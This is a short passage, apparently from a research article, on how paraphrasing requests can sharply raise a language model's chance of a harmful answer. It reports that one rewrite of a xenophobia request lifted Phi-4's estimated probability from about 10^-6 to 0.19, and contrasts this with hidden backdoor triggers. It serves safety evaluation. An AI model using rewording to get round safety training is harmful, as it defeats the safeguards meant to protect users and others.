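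Small changes in wording can greatly affect a model's behavior even without a planted trigger. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to get around the safety training. The most effective rewrite of one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer from about $10^{-6}$ to 0.19.

They then used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. This is easier than predicting the effect of an unknown trigger, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first, and the split was random, so nearly every request in the second group had a close paraphrase in the first. An isolated trigger would have no similar prompts in the evaluation set.
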